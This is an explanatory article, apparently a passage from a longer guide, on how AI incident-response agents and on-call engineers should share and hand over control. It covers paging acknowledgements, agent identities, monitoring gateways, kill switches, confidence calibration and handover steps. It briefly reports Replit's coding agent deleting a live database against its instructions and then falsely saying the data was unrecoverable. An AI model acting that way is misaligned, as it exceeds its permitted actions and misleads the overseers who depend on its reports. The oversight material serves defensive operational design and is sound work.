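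A PagerDuty employee has described the effect of such an acknowledgement differently. In *Can't update incident assignee with API* (2023), a customer, Moss-Ennis, tried to have a program acknowledge an incident and assign it to a chosen user in one request. PagerDuty instead assigned the incident to the user whose address was in the request's "From" field. The employee replied that this was correct, because the user who acknowledges an incident takes ownership of it.

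The two accounts may be compatible. Check Point's step might assign nobody, and PagerDuty might then make the owner of the email address responsible. A customer can check by running the step on a test incident and looking at the assignee. Either way, the calls stop, and PagerDuty by default sends no message about it. The supposed owner may be an administrator who set up the connection months ago and doesn't know they are responsible.

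### The checkout, minute by minute

Suppose the checkout fails at 02:00 and the first engineer sleeps through the page. PagerDuty is due to page the second engineer at minute 10, and the team has set the acknowledgement timeout to 30 minutes. The agent finds the faulty setting by minute 5 but needs a person's approval to revert it. The agent's PagerDuty account sends notifications to a mailbox that nobody reads at night. Once awake, an engineer needs ten minutes to log in, read the proposal and approve it.

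| Minute | If the agent acknowledges | If the agent works alongside the page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PagerDuty notifies the first engineer, who is asleep | The same |
| 1 | The agent acknowledges; PagerDuty stops notifying the first engineer and will not call the second | PagerDuty keeps trying the first engineer |
| 5 | The agent posts its proposal; nobody awake knows of the incident | The agent posts its proposal; nobody awake knows of the incident |
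| 10 | Nobody gets a page | PagerDuty pages the second engineer, who wakes up |
| 20 | Still nobody awake knows | The second engineer approves the repair |
| 31 | The acknowledgement times out; PagerDuty notifies the agent's unread mailbox | The checkout is working |
| 41 | PagerDuty pages the second engineer, if the ten-minute timer starts again from zero | |
| 51 | The second engineer approves the repair | |

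At ten orders a minute, the shop loses about 510 orders if the agent acknowledges the alert and 200 if it doesn't. The agent's diagnosis is equally good in both cases, so the extra 31 minutes come entirely from the acknowledgment recorded in the paging system.

If the acknowledgement timeout is off, as it is by default, nothing happens at minute 31, and the outage may last until a customer complains or someone wakes up. Even with the timeout on, the agent might see the incident return to the triggered state and acknowledge it again, which would silence the alert for another half hour. A team should test for that before relying on the timeout.

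The comparison is fairer to Microsoft's design if the agent is allowed to undo the change by itself. Suppose its repair works seven times in ten, as in the earlier example, and is finished at minute 5. When it works, the alert clears and the incident closes. The second engineer isn't woken in either design, because the page was not due until minute 10.

The designs differ in the other three cases, when the agent's repair fails and the shop needs a person. If the agent acknowledges the incident, the shop loses an average of 188 orders per incident, compared with 95 if the agent leaves the calls running. These figures depend on the invented settings, but the reason for the gap does not. An agent can repair an incident without acknowledging it. Acknowledging it mostly spares the first engineer some noise on their phone, and it removes the protection against the agent being wrong.

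### Keeping a person informed

The most direct remedy is to let only people acknowledge incidents. Azure SRE Agent can work this way because Microsoft requires its PagerDuty key (the credential that lets the agent use PagerDuty) to have only read access, unless the agent will acknowledge incidents, resolve them or add notes. With a read-only key, the agent's findings have to reach engineers another way, such as through a link in the team's chat channel. Engineers will also be called about some problems that the agent is about to fix.

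*The On-Call Runbook* essay proposes a stricter version, in which nobody could claim ownership without a short-lived digital token sent to the on-call engineer's phone. This would stop a badly configured agent from taking an incident by accident. It would also lock out an engineer whose phone had died, so the team would need a second way to issue the token.

A gentler option is a separate "agent investigating" state, which shows that the agent is working while the calls continue. The essay distinguishes "received", which any person or program may record, from "owned", which only an authorised person on the rota may record. Only "owned" stops the escalation timer. PagerDuty's three states don't include "agent investigating", but an agent can get much of the benefit by adding a note to the incident.

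Snoozing a page in Datadog comes fairly close to such a state. It pauses the calls for a chosen time without making anyone the owner, and the page stays in the triggered state. If nobody acknowledges or resolves the page in that time, the calls resume. Only the responder whom Datadog is currently notifying can snooze a page, so an agent would need a place on the escalation list. A snooze still delays the call to a person, and the checkout would lose 100 orders in ten minutes, the shortest preset. People may also read "agent investigating" as "somebody is dealing with it", as the commander in the essay did before going back to sleep.

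Splunk, which also sells paging software, has a feature for incidents involving several teams that could help here. According to Splunk's *Multi-responder incidents*, an incident that requires several responders does not count as acknowledged until each of them has accepted it. If a team listed the agent and the on-call engineer as separate responders, the agent could accept its part without accepting the engineer's. However, an engineer would then have to respond to every such incident, including the trivial ones.

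Short acknowledgement timeouts are easier to introduce because they only require a settings change. With a five-minute timeout, the checkout incident would return to the triggered state at minute 6, PagerDuty would page the second engineer at minute 16, and the repair would come at minute 26. The shop would lose 260 orders instead of 510. But the timeout applies to everyone who works on that service. An engineer working on a difficult repair would get a new notification every five minutes unless they remembered to snooze the incident. People who get too many needless notifications start dismissing them unread.

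Datadog offers a more selective approach. A team can set its monitoring to repeat an alert while a problem continues, and a repeat alert returns an acknowledged page to the triggered state. The calls then resume from the step they had reached. This works well for the checkout, where failed payments are easy to measure, but less well for an attack, where the symptoms may disappear while the attacker is still in the system. How long to wait for a person is a separate decision that depends on the harm each minute causes.

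A team can also name a person as backup for each incident the agent owns. That person doesn't have to do the work, but must know about the incident and be able to take it over. In PagerDuty, the team should assign the incident to the escalation list and treat whoever answers as the named person. According to PagerDuty's *Reassign Incidents*, assigning an incident to one user switches off its escalation list, so nobody else gets a call if that user doesn't answer. If the checkout team assigned the incident to the first engineer, who is asleep, PagerDuty wouldn't call the second.

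For the checkout, the best starting point is probably to let only people acknowledge the alert, but allow the agent to undo the faulty setting. The agent then has ten minutes to fix the problem before the alert wakes the second engineer. If the calls to the first engineer prove too disruptive, the team could put an account for the agent first on the list and the engineer second, with a delay of two or three minutes between them. The system would then call the engineer unless the problem had gone away.

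Letting the agent acknowledge the alert makes more sense for minor incidents that can wait until morning. The team can set the timeout so that any unfinished incident returns to a person at the start of the working day.

### Why the agent needs its own identity

All of these remedies depend on the paging system distinguishing the agent from a person, which it often can't do. For example, Azure SRE Agent needs a key that belongs to a particular user to acknowledge incidents in PagerDuty, because PagerDuty requires an email address for each acknowledgement. In Microsoft's tutorial, the administrator creates this key under "User Settings". PagerDuty will then record every incident the agent acknowledges as the administrator's, unless the administrator has first made a separate account for the agent.

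Suppose the first engineer on the checkout rota had set up the connection. The record would show that this engineer accepted the incident at 02:01 and then did nothing for half an hour. The engineer was asleep the whole time, but a reviewer could not tell that from PagerDuty's timeline alone. The agent's database marks the incidents it resolved, but Microsoft does not copy that mark to PagerDuty, so the reviewer would have to know to check both.

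Google requires every agent to have an identity distinct from any person's. One reason is that some actions are for people only, and a system can't enforce that if an agent logs in as a person. For example, a rule that only engineers may acknowledge an alert wouldn't stop an agent using an engineer's account. Google also wants to trace each action to a specific agent and keep a permanent record from which investigators can reconstruct what the agent did.

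Giving an agent its own identity also lets a team limit its permissions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn against running agents with their developers' standing credentials, because a single bad instruction could then bring down services around the world. In a disputed 2025 case, an agent at Amazon held its operator's permissions. An engineer may need broad access for a rare emergency, but an agent that reverts one kind of setting change needs very little. A separate identity also lets a team cut off a misbehaving agent without locking out the engineer who has to repair the damage.

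At its 2026 Ignite conference, Microsoft gave Azure SRE Agent its own identity in Entra, the company's system for managing logins and permissions. According to Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog, when the agent works in Amazon's cloud, the logs there can show its activity under a name beginning "AzureSREAgent-". The name stays the same across investigations, so a reviewer can see which agent acted but has to use other details, such as the time, to identify the incident.

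The agent still needs a user's key for PagerDuty, so it can appear under its own name in the cloud and under an engineer's name in PagerDuty. The checkout team can avoid this by creating a PagerDuty account called something like "Checkout agent" and using that account's key. The team should also make sure that the account's notifications reach the engineer on call, because when an acknowledgement times out, PagerDuty first notifies whoever holds the incident.

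## Deciding when control should change hands

A paging system calls the next person when nobody acknowledges an alert, but it does not help when an engineer or agent has acknowledged the alert and is making the wrong repair. For those cases, a team needs triggers, which are conditions set in advance that transfer control or send a page.

Paging a person and stopping the agent are separate decisions, because a page interrupts someone's sleep, while stopping the agent can prolong the outage if nobody is ready to take over. For each trigger, the team should decide whom to page and what the agent may still do until that person arrives.

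### Who can notice the problem

| Who notices | Typical trigger | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It finds no cause, or the case falls outside its limits | A wrong diagnosis that the agent treats as correct |
| A separate checking program | The proposed action has become too risky | A safe action that fixes nothing |
| A clock | The service has not improved by a deadline | Serious harm before the deadline |
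| A person | The agent's account does not fit what the person knows | Anything that happens while nobody is watching |

Google's AI Operator already calls a person in both of the cases in the first row. The research agent *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) has a more detailed set of cases. It investigates failures on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. An investigation normally ends with a final report that passes a check. It can end in five other ways: the agent replies without using a tool, runs too many rounds of investigation, uses up its allowance of tool calls, gets an error from the language model, or has no working tools. ARGUS can only read data, so a person always decides what to do next. A team whose agent also makes repairs could page someone whenever an investigation ends in any of those five ways.

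ARGUS also checks the final report and rejects it if it lacks the minimum evidence for that kind of alert. If a program keeps crashing and restarting, for example, the agent must have looked at both the program's state and its logs. This prevents hasty diagnoses, though an agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from complete evidence.

Failed requests for data are another trigger that ordinary software can detect. In ten test failures, 7 of ARGUS's 82 tool calls failed, all because the agent lacked permissions or credentials. But this trigger misses any system the agent isn't connected to. One engineer described a real failure in which ARGUS correctly found that Kubernetes could not fetch a piece of software. A clean-up rule in Amazon's cloud had deleted the software, but ARGUS could not see this, and its report did not indicate that anything was missing.

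A separate program can check an agent's plan without relying on the agent's own assessment. At Google, agents send every proposed change through a gateway, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the Actuation Agent. The gateway does a dry run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident, and checks for other actions in progress. If an agent asks to act alone (L3) and the gateway detects increased risk or an abnormal state in the live service, it downgrades the request to L2, holds the action, and asks an engineer to approve it.

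This live downgrade is probably the best safeguard in the table against a dangerous action, but it has two limits. First, the gateway checks whether an action is safe, not whether it will help. Claude's repeated advice to add servers when Anthropic's cache had broken might have passed every check. Second, the downgrade can happen when everyone is asleep, which turns a two-minute repair into a long wait, so the approval request should go out as a page rather than a chat message.

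Google also requires circuit breakers, which cut an agent off if it gets into a loop or uses too many resources. ARGUS has a small one for each of its data sources. After a set number of consecutive failures, ARGUS stops using the source and tries again later. It doesn't count failures caused by a badly written query, because the source isn't at fault. A team that counts an agent's errors needs to make similar distinctions, or it will take control away from the agent for trivial mistakes.

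The clock, in the third row, can bring in a person even when nobody has diagnosed the failure. Without a deadline, an agent that investigates again after each failed repair, as AI Operator does, could keep trying repairs for an hour. The deadline for calling a person should run from the start of the harm, so that a new attempt doesn't reset it.

People can step in for reasons that no program has a rule for, such as knowing that a supplier is doing maintenance that night. An engineer can supply such a fact without taking over, by commenting on any step of AI Operator's reasoning or redirecting it. Google has a "Red Button" for cases of real distrust. It can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 from all agents at once. A team should let any responder use such a button without first proving the agent wrong, since a mistaken stop usually loses only a few minutes.

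All of these triggers have to fire early enough for whoever takes over to act. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that calling a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to act. If the checkout's database will be full in five minutes and an engineer needs ten to log in, the trigger has fired too late.

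### Why the agent's confidence is not enough

Recent measurements suggest that paging someone whenever the agent's stated confidence falls below, say, 70% would miss most failures.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance that each solution was right. The estimates for GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 73%, but it succeeded 35% of the time. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. Across all the ways of asking for an estimate, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, so a rule that transferred control when the estimate fell below 70% would have missed those failures.

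Asking agents partway through a task how confident they were didn't solve the problem. Their confidence usually fell as the work went on, but about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Three quarters of the way through, Gemini's average estimate was 67% and Claude's was 17%. A team that called in a person whenever the estimate was below 50% would have done so for most of Claude's tasks and far fewer of Gemini's, even though the two models succeeded about equally often. A team that changes its agent's model would at least have to set the threshold again.

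Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found a similar gap in long research tasks. Halfway through, five openly available models had an average confidence of 77% and a success rate of 31%. The researchers measured how well confidence separated successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. No measure of uncertainty scored above 0.60 at the halfway point, but stated confidence scored 0.85 at the end.

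Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to how agents search. An agent often drops one line of inquiry and starts another, and its confidence in an abandoned lead has little to do with its final answer. On one set of questions, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs. In command-line tasks, where early actions limit what an agent can do later, agents changed direction less often, and their confidence at the halfway point was more informative, scoring between 0.66 and 0.78 for three models.

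An incident involves both kinds of work. Diagnosis resembles research, because the agent mostly reads and can drop a theory without doing harm, while repair resembles the command-line tasks. If the results carry over to incidents, the agent's confidence is least informative during diagnosis, when the team most wants to know whether to wake someone. It becomes more informative once the agent starts changing the live service, but by then a mistake can do damage.

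Gathering evidence may make agents too confident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports this effect for tools such as web search, which return a lot of unreliable material. A company's own logs may be less misleading, but an on-call agent like the one at Kiro mostly gathers evidence, so it may still become overconfident.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's stated confidence can still be used to rank cases from more to less doubtful, but should not be read as a probability without recalibration. To recalibrate it, a team would collect the past incidents in which its agent reported 80% confidence, for example, and count how many diagnoses were right. The models in these studies are no longer the newest, which is another reason for a team to measure its own agent.

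An early version of ARGUS reported its own confidence, but the score varied between runs of the same failure. Senja and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in the later version by computing a confidence label from the evidence. A "Very High" label requires every tool call to succeed and at least two kinds of background material, such as a written procedure and a similar past incident, to match the alert.

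The new label is consistent, but it measures how complete the evidence is, not whether the diagnosis is right. Under the published rules, seven of the ten test failures would be labeled "Very High" and three "High". Raters found fault with the diagnosis or the recommended fix in three tests, all of which would have been labeled "Very High". In one of these, every call succeeded, but the recommended fix was for the engineer to look in a registry that did not hold the software. Ten tests are too few to show that the label is useless, but they do show that complete evidence is no reason to cancel a page.

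Several engineers who tried ARGUS sensibly suggested that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but nothing should be able to raise it. A team can treat confidence the same way. It can call in a person when confidence is low, but it should never let high confidence override a deadline, a failed check or a worried engineer.

It may also help to ask a second agent to find fault with the first one's work. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks that it gave a 70% or higher chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the agent gave a small fix an 85% chance in an ordinary review, but only 25% in a critical review, after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information. Asking the agent to look for bugs roughly doubled the cost of a review, to $0.52. The results were also uneven,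 since GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad solutions.

The specific objection may be more useful than the new number. If the second agent says that the checkout errors began before the setting changed, an engineer or a simple program can check that against the recorded times.

### What error counts miss

Conventional monitoring looks for failures in things such as requests, commands and health checks, so it can miss an agent that does great harm while all of its commands succeed. In July 2025, for example, Replit's AI coding agent successfully ran a command that deleted a live database, even though its instructions restricted changes. It then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable.

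Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, argues that teams need triggers based on the meaning of an agent's actions. Examples include an unexpected chain of actions, an agent that gains extra permissions partway through a task, and an irreversible action outside the task's declared scope. Iyer did not measure how well such triggers work.

The declared scope is the easiest of these to check. If the agent's task is to undo one checkout setting, the gateway can compare each proposed action with that description, without using AI, and refuse a database deletion.

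Harmful chains of actions are harder to catch because each step may be within the rules. Suppose the agent restarts half the checkout servers, moves traffic to the other half to protect customers, and then restarts those as well because they are now slow. Each action has a reasonable purpose, but together they take the shop offline. A limit on how many servers may restart within ten minutes would catch this sequence. To catch a sequence nobody has thought of, a person or a second agent has to follow what the first agent is doing and ask whether it still makes sense.

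### Planning more than one transfer

Each trigger described so far leads to a single transfer, from the agent to a person. That can fail if the person doesn't answer. A research group at the University of Southern California ran into this problem in 2000, before agents used language models, and its solution is still useful.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software agents called Fridays, which managed meetings for members of a research group. If a user was running late, the agent had to decide whether to tell the others to wait. The user usually knew best but might not reply. In the first version, the agent asked the user and waited indefinitely while everyone else sat in the meeting room. The group then added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. One agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research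 meeting when the time ran out. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

The researchers concluded that an agent should plan a sequence of moves in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. H gives the decision to the human, and A gives it to the agent. H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, then letting the agent decide. D changes the plan to allow more time for the decision, for example by postponing a meeting. HDA means asking the human, postponing the meeting if no answer comes, and letting the agent decide if there is still no answer. The sequence stops as soon as someone makes the decision.

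To compare strategies, the model uses the expected quality of each party's decision (EQ), the chance that the human replies at each moment (P) and the accumulated cost of waiting (W). If quality stays constant, the expected value of asking the human and taking the decision back at time T is:

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [EQ_H − W(t)] dt + [EQ_A − W(T)] × (chance of no reply by T)

The first part covers replies that come in time and values each at the quality of the human's decision minus a penalty for the wait. The second covers the case where no reply comes in time and the agent decides after the full wait. A strategy with D also includes a penalty for buying time and the reduction in the waiting penalty afterwards.

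The results depended heavily on whether the user was likely to answer. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once scored 14.8, asking and then taking the decision back scored 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, no better than acting at once. Getting extra time was most valuable when the chance of a reply was moderate. It changes little if the user will almost certainly answer soon or almost certainly won't.

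In 70% of randomly generated cases with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best strategy included more than one transfer of control. But a team doesn't always need elaborate planning. When Friday chose speakers for research meetings, conditions varied so little that three lines of code could replace the planning program with nearly the same results.

The planning version ran for months without repeating the earlier failures. That is encouraging, but only about ten colleagues used it, and a badly handled meeting is much less serious than an outage. Users could also override the calculation with fixed rules, such as one that stopped Friday from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. An operations team needs the same option, for example to stop an agent from deleting a database on its own, no matter how long a person takes to respond.

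Mirsky and colleagues suggest using these strategies to decide when today's agents should act, ask for information, seek permission or return control. They note that the models would have to account for uncertain tool results, whether actions can be undone and whether people are available. Nobody has yet shown how well this works in live incidents, but a team can do a simple version of the calculation by hand.

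### How long to wait for a person

Suppose a repair takes two minutes, whoever makes it. The agent chooses the wrong repair with probability 0.20, and a person with probability 0.05. A page has just gone out, and the person will be ready to act after 12 minutes on average. A wrong repair does as much harm as L extra minutes of outage.

If the agent acts now, the expected outage is 2 + 0.20L minutes, where L is the number of minutes a mistake would add. If it waits for the person, the expected outage is 12 + 2 + 0.05L, or 14 + 0.05L minutes. The two are equal when 0.15L = 12, which gives L = 80. The agent should act if a mistake would add less than 80 minutes, and wait if it would add more.

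This fits the earlier choices for the checkout. The agent should go ahead and undo a setting, because undoing one that was not to blame wastes perhaps a few minutes. It should wait before deleting the order database, since doing that by mistake could be equivalent to losing thousands of minutes.

Setting a deadline, such as having the agent wait ten minutes and then act anyway, is never the best choice if the person is equally likely to arrive in any given minute and each minute of delay does the same harm. After ten minutes of silence, the expected wait is still 12 minutes. The agent can't recover the ten minutes already lost, so the break-even point is still L = 80.

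The same result follows from the cost of waiting until a deadline T and then acting:

Expected cost = 14 + 0.05L + (0.15L − 12) e^(−T/12)

The last term shrinks as the deadline T grows. If L is above 80, the term is a cost and the agent should wait indefinitely, but if L is below 80, it is a saving and the agent should not wait at all. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the cost of waiting does not accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over control should never take it back.

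A deadline makes sense when one of those conditions fails. The rule is to keep waiting while the chance that the person arrives in the next minute, multiplied by the harm their better judgement would avoid, exceeds the harm caused by waiting that minute.

The chance of a reply usually falls as time passes, because silence suggests that something has gone wrong with the page. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the page never reaches anyone, and L is 120. The person's better judgement is then worth 0.15 × 120 = 18 minutes. At first, the chance that the person arrives in the next minute is 7.5%, so waiting a minute gains an expected 1.35 minutes, which is more than the minute spent. After 18 minutes of silence, the chance that anyone is coming has fallen from 90% to 67%, and the chance of an arrival in the next minute is about one in 18. The expected gain from waiting another minute is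 then only about one minute, so the agent should act. The expected total loss under this plan is 23.6 minutes, compared with 26 if the agent had acted at once. If it waited without a limit, one outage in ten would last until someone happened to notice.

A rising rate of harm also creates a deadline. Suppose the page always gets through, but after 15 minutes other services start to fail and the harm per minute doubles. With L still at 120, each minute of waiting avoids as much harm as the incident causes in 1.5 minutes at the original rate, so waiting is worthwhile only until the rate doubles. The agent should start its repair at minute 13 so that it finishes before then.

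The shop may also be able to reduce the harm while it waits, for example by accepting orders during the outage and charging customers' cards later. If that halves the harm per minute and setting it up adds the equivalent of two minutes, waiting for a person comes to 2 + 7 + 0.05L. The break-even point falls from 80 to about 47, so waiting is the right choice in more cases.

The agent's chance of error is the least reliable number in the calculation, and a team that takes it from the agent's stated confidence could make a serious mistake. With the halfway figures from Li and colleagues, a stated confidence of 77% implies an error rate of 23% and a break-even point of about 67. The actual success rate of 31% implies an error rate of 69% and a break-even point of about 19. A team that relied on the stated confidence would let the agent act alone in many cases where it should have waited. Teams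 should instead use the agent's record on similar incidents, and choose a cautious figure if that record is short.

### When one mistake predicts another

The calculation also assumes that the agent's error rate stays the same throughout the incident. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that it doesn't. In one recorded session, a coding agent tried to read a file in the wrong place after an earlier search had shown the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already seen it in the code. A false belief can stay in the agent's working notes and lead to further mistakes.

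The researchers represented this with a Hawkes model, which statisticians also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of errors has a constant background level. Each error raises the rate, and the increase then fades:

Error rate now = background rate + the remaining effect of each earlier error

One study tested whether a model that used earlier errors to predict later ones did better than a model that had the same information about the task but ignored earlier errors. For one dataset, it fitted both models to some coding sessions and tested them on 78 others, which contained 52 errors. The model that used earlier errors predicted the timing of errors better, by 10.0 units of log-likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). That is about 0.2 units per error, roughly as if the model had given each error a 20% higher probability. It also predicted errors better in a second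 dataset, of agents working on tasks with conflicting goals.

The improvement is real but modest, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. People cannot reliably predict an agent's next mistake from its last one, but a mistake is still a reason to reconsider who should be in control. If one error raised the agent's chance of another from 0.20 to 0.35, the break-even point in the outage example would fall from 80 to 40. A repair the team was happy to leave to the agent at the start might then need a person.

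Yan and colleagues also trained a program to decide when a person should take over from an agent and when to hand the work back. It weighed the quality of the work against the use of people's time, the risk of further errors and a penalty for each switch. When the agent started in control, the program scored −93.6 (higher is better), compared with −98.1 if the agent kept control throughout. When a person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 if the person kept control. Without the detailed memory of earlier errors, the program did worse from both starting points, and when a person started in control, it did worse than leaving that person in charge.

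The amount of human control depended strongly on the assumptions. When the agent started in control, people had control 0.9% of the time if errors had half the normal tendency to cause more errors, and 74% of the time if they had one and a half times that tendency. Making human work more expensive reduced the time people spent in control. A team therefore can't copy a takeover rule from another company whose agent makes different mistakes.

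These policy results come entirely from a simulation. Yan and colleagues assumed that human checking makes errors less likely to spread and that the supervisor sees each error promptly. The second assumption is doubtful for incidents, because a wrong diagnosis can look plausible for some time. They acknowledge that late detection would let errors build up before a takeover and could make steady supervision more valuable.

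A team can start by basing transfers of control on the mistakes it notices. If an engineer has corrected the agent twice in the same incident, or two of the agent's repairs have failed, the agent could lose its authority to act but keep investigating. Counting mistakes across the whole incident matters more than the exact limit, because an agent that starts a new line of investigation may carry the same false belief into it.

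### Giving control back to the agent

A person who takes over an incident shouldn't have to keep control until it ends, since they may be needed elsewhere or the remaining work may be routine. But returning control too soon can put the same agent back in charge of the same problem.

Before the agent regains any authority, the service must have recovered. *SRE-Marathon*, the benchmark that tests agents over long periods, counts a fault with visible symptoms as repaired only if the symptoms disappear and stay away. A team could use the same standard and require, for example, 30 minutes of successful payments. The team also shouldn't treat a single cleared alert as proof of recovery. In the benchmark's three test applications, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one fault, so the cleared alert may have concerned only part of the problem.

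A successful repair also doesn't prove that the agent understood the fault. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) tested several agents on 90 simulated failures. The most successful agent at mitigation fixed 78.5% of them, but no agent correctly diagnosed more than 72.6%, so that agent must have fixed some faults it had misdiagnosed. Newer agents do better on this benchmark, but a repair made without a correct diagnosis is still a poor reason to trust an agent with the next fault.

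Some failures also outlast their original cause. In one SREGym test, a brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out. The software then retries each request up to 30 times, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the shortage ends. An agent that looks only for the original cause may find nothing wrong. So the person handing back control should know why the service recovered, or at least tell the agent what remains unexplained.

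The second requirement is that the reason for the takeover no longer applies. If the gateway downgraded the agent because regional traffic was high, control can return when traffic falls. If an engineer stopped the agent because its diagnosis was wrong, someone must first correct the diagnosis, perhaps by adding a note or restarting the agent without its earlier conclusions. In the model by Yan and colleagues, the extra risk fades as time passes without errors, which may be too optimistic for an agent that still has the mistaken diagnosis in its records.

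Control can return to an agent in stages. Google promotes new agents from L2 to L3 one kind of situation at a time, after they have shown good results. A team could restore control to an agent that has just lost it in the same way, but faster. The six engineers who tried ARGUS favoured a similar progression, from a short list of permitted commands to changes that can only restrict access, and none of them proposed full autonomy.

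The remaining danger is rapid switching. An agent might hand an incident to a person when errors rise above 5%, take it back when they fall to 4.9%, and hand it over again a minute later. Each handover takes time, and people are slow to regain a full understanding of an incident. Brief disturbances that would have ended without help can also cause this switching.

Counting the time lost in each transfer largely prevents this. Suppose that each transfer adds three minutes to the outage because the receiver has to catch up. An agent in control should then wait for a person only if L is above (12 + 3) ÷ 0.15 = 100, up from 80. Once the person is at the keyboard, the wait is over, and the only reason to return control is to free them for other work. If that is worth nine minutes, the net gain is six, and control should return only if L is below 6 ÷ 0.15 = 40. When a mistake would add between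 40 and 100 minutes, whoever has control should keep it.

In Yan and colleagues' simulation, a higher penalty for switching likewise made both the person and the agent keep control for longer. After the meeting that was moved almost 50 times, Scerri and colleagues also ruled out a fourth postponement, so Friday had to consider one long delay instead of many short ones.

During an outage, the conditions for taking control from the agent should differ from the conditions for returning it. After taking control, engineers should wait a minimum time before giving it back. They must always be able to stop a harmful action immediately, even if the agent regained control a minute ago.

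For the checkout, the agent could keep reading logs throughout a takeover, since that does no harm. It could propose repairs again once payments had worked for 30 minutes. Permission to undo settings on its own could wait until the next morning, when a rested person can review what the agent did and decide whether its mistake was specific to this incident or will happen again.

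## Carrying out the handover

A change of control can go wrong even when it was triggered correctly. An engineer and an agent may both act as owner and undo each other's repairs, or each may leave the repair to the other while the outage continues. A handover avoids both problems because the giver offers control and the receiver explicitly accepts it. In a takeover, the receiver imposes the change, normally by stopping an agent.

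### How commanders and pilots hand over

At Google, an outgoing incident commander briefs the successor, by phone or video call if they are in different places. The outgoing commander then says, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the successor firmly accepts. Everyone else working on the incident hears about the change too.

In the story of Mary and Sabrina, Google allows an hour for the handover. Sabrina starts looking for replacements at 5 p.m., holds a short call for everyone at 5:45, and hands over to another office at 6. Google considers keeping a live incident document the commander's most important responsibility. The document can be messy, but it should have the most important information at the top, and the team should not store it on the failed system.

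The Incident Command System, which American emergency services use, has a more formal procedure. *Transfer of Command*, a training sheet, divides it into five steps. The incoming commander assesses the situation with the outgoing one, receives a briefing (face to face if possible), chooses the time of the transfer, has everyone at the incident notified, and may give the outgoing commander another job. The briefing covers what has happened, the current plan, who is doing what, which resources are on their way, and how the incident might develop. A standard form, ICS 201, records much of this and has room for a sketch map.

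Pilots use the shortest handover procedure. Under *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, the instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student replies, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence. Whoever gives up control should also look to see that the other person has the controls. A student returning control keeps flying until the instructor claims it. The FAA recommends this procedure because numerous accidents have followed misunderstandings about who was flying. It calls the procedure proven but gives no figures.

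### What carries over to an agent

The pilots' visual check is very useful when an agent hands over control, because the agent might announce that it has given up control while one of its commands is still running. The engineer should therefore look at the list of actions in progress and the agent's current permissions, which are the closest equivalent to seeing who is holding the controls.

The rule that the giver keeps flying is less strict for incidents, because an aircraft needs a pilot at every moment but most services can go a minute or two without a change. The agent can usually stop making changes before the handover and keep watching. It should continue only if its changes are keeping the service running, for example if it is adding servers every few minutes to handle rising traffic.

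Asking "okay?" at handover, as Google does, works less well when an AI agent is taking over. A tired engineer may hesitate before answering, which is a useful warning. An agent will probably say yes whether or not it has the data and permissions for the job, so the team needs to test those directly.

*Transfer of Command* also tells commanders that a transfer is normal when an incident grows and does not reflect on their competence. A transfer from an agent sometimes does reflect on the agent's competence, so the engineer needs to know whether the agent called because the incident went beyond its limits or because its repairs kept failing. If its repairs kept failing, its account of the incident is also less reliable.

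*Unified Command*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes another arrangement that looks like shared ownership. Several emergency agencies can manage an incident through objectives they approve jointly, with no single commander. This works because each agency has its own legal authority and remains accountable for how it uses that authority. An AI agent has only the authority its team delegates to it, so an engineer and an agent should not run an incident this way. The arrangement would make more sense between the shop and its payment provider. A person from each company would agree on priorities, and each company's agents would change only that company's systems.

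### The steps in order

These practices, with a few additions for agents, give a procedure of eight steps:

1. Freeze or finish the actions under way. The giver starts no new changes and brings any unfinished one to a safe stopping point.
2. State the condition of the service, meaning what customers can and cannot do now and whether it is getting better or worse.
3. List what the giver tried, with times and results, and everything that is still running. Include temporary changes, such as an alarm that someone has switched off.
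4. Separate evidence from guesses. "The errors began two minutes after the change" is evidence, while "the change caused the errors" is a guess.
5. Transfer permissions. The receiver gets access and checks that it works before the giver loses any, because otherwise there may be a time when nobody can act.
6. Obtain explicit acceptance. The receiver repeats the main points, names a first action and says, "I have the checkout." The giver's permission to make changes ends at that moment.
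7. Announce the new owner to everyone involved, with the time of the change, and update the paging system.
8. Keep the giver available for questions.

Both sides can briefly change the service during step 5, but this is safe because changes were frozen in step 1. If the harm is growing quickly, the giver can freeze changes, state the condition of the service and get the receiver's acceptance in under a minute. The giver can then finish the briefing while the receiver works.

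### Do structured handovers help?

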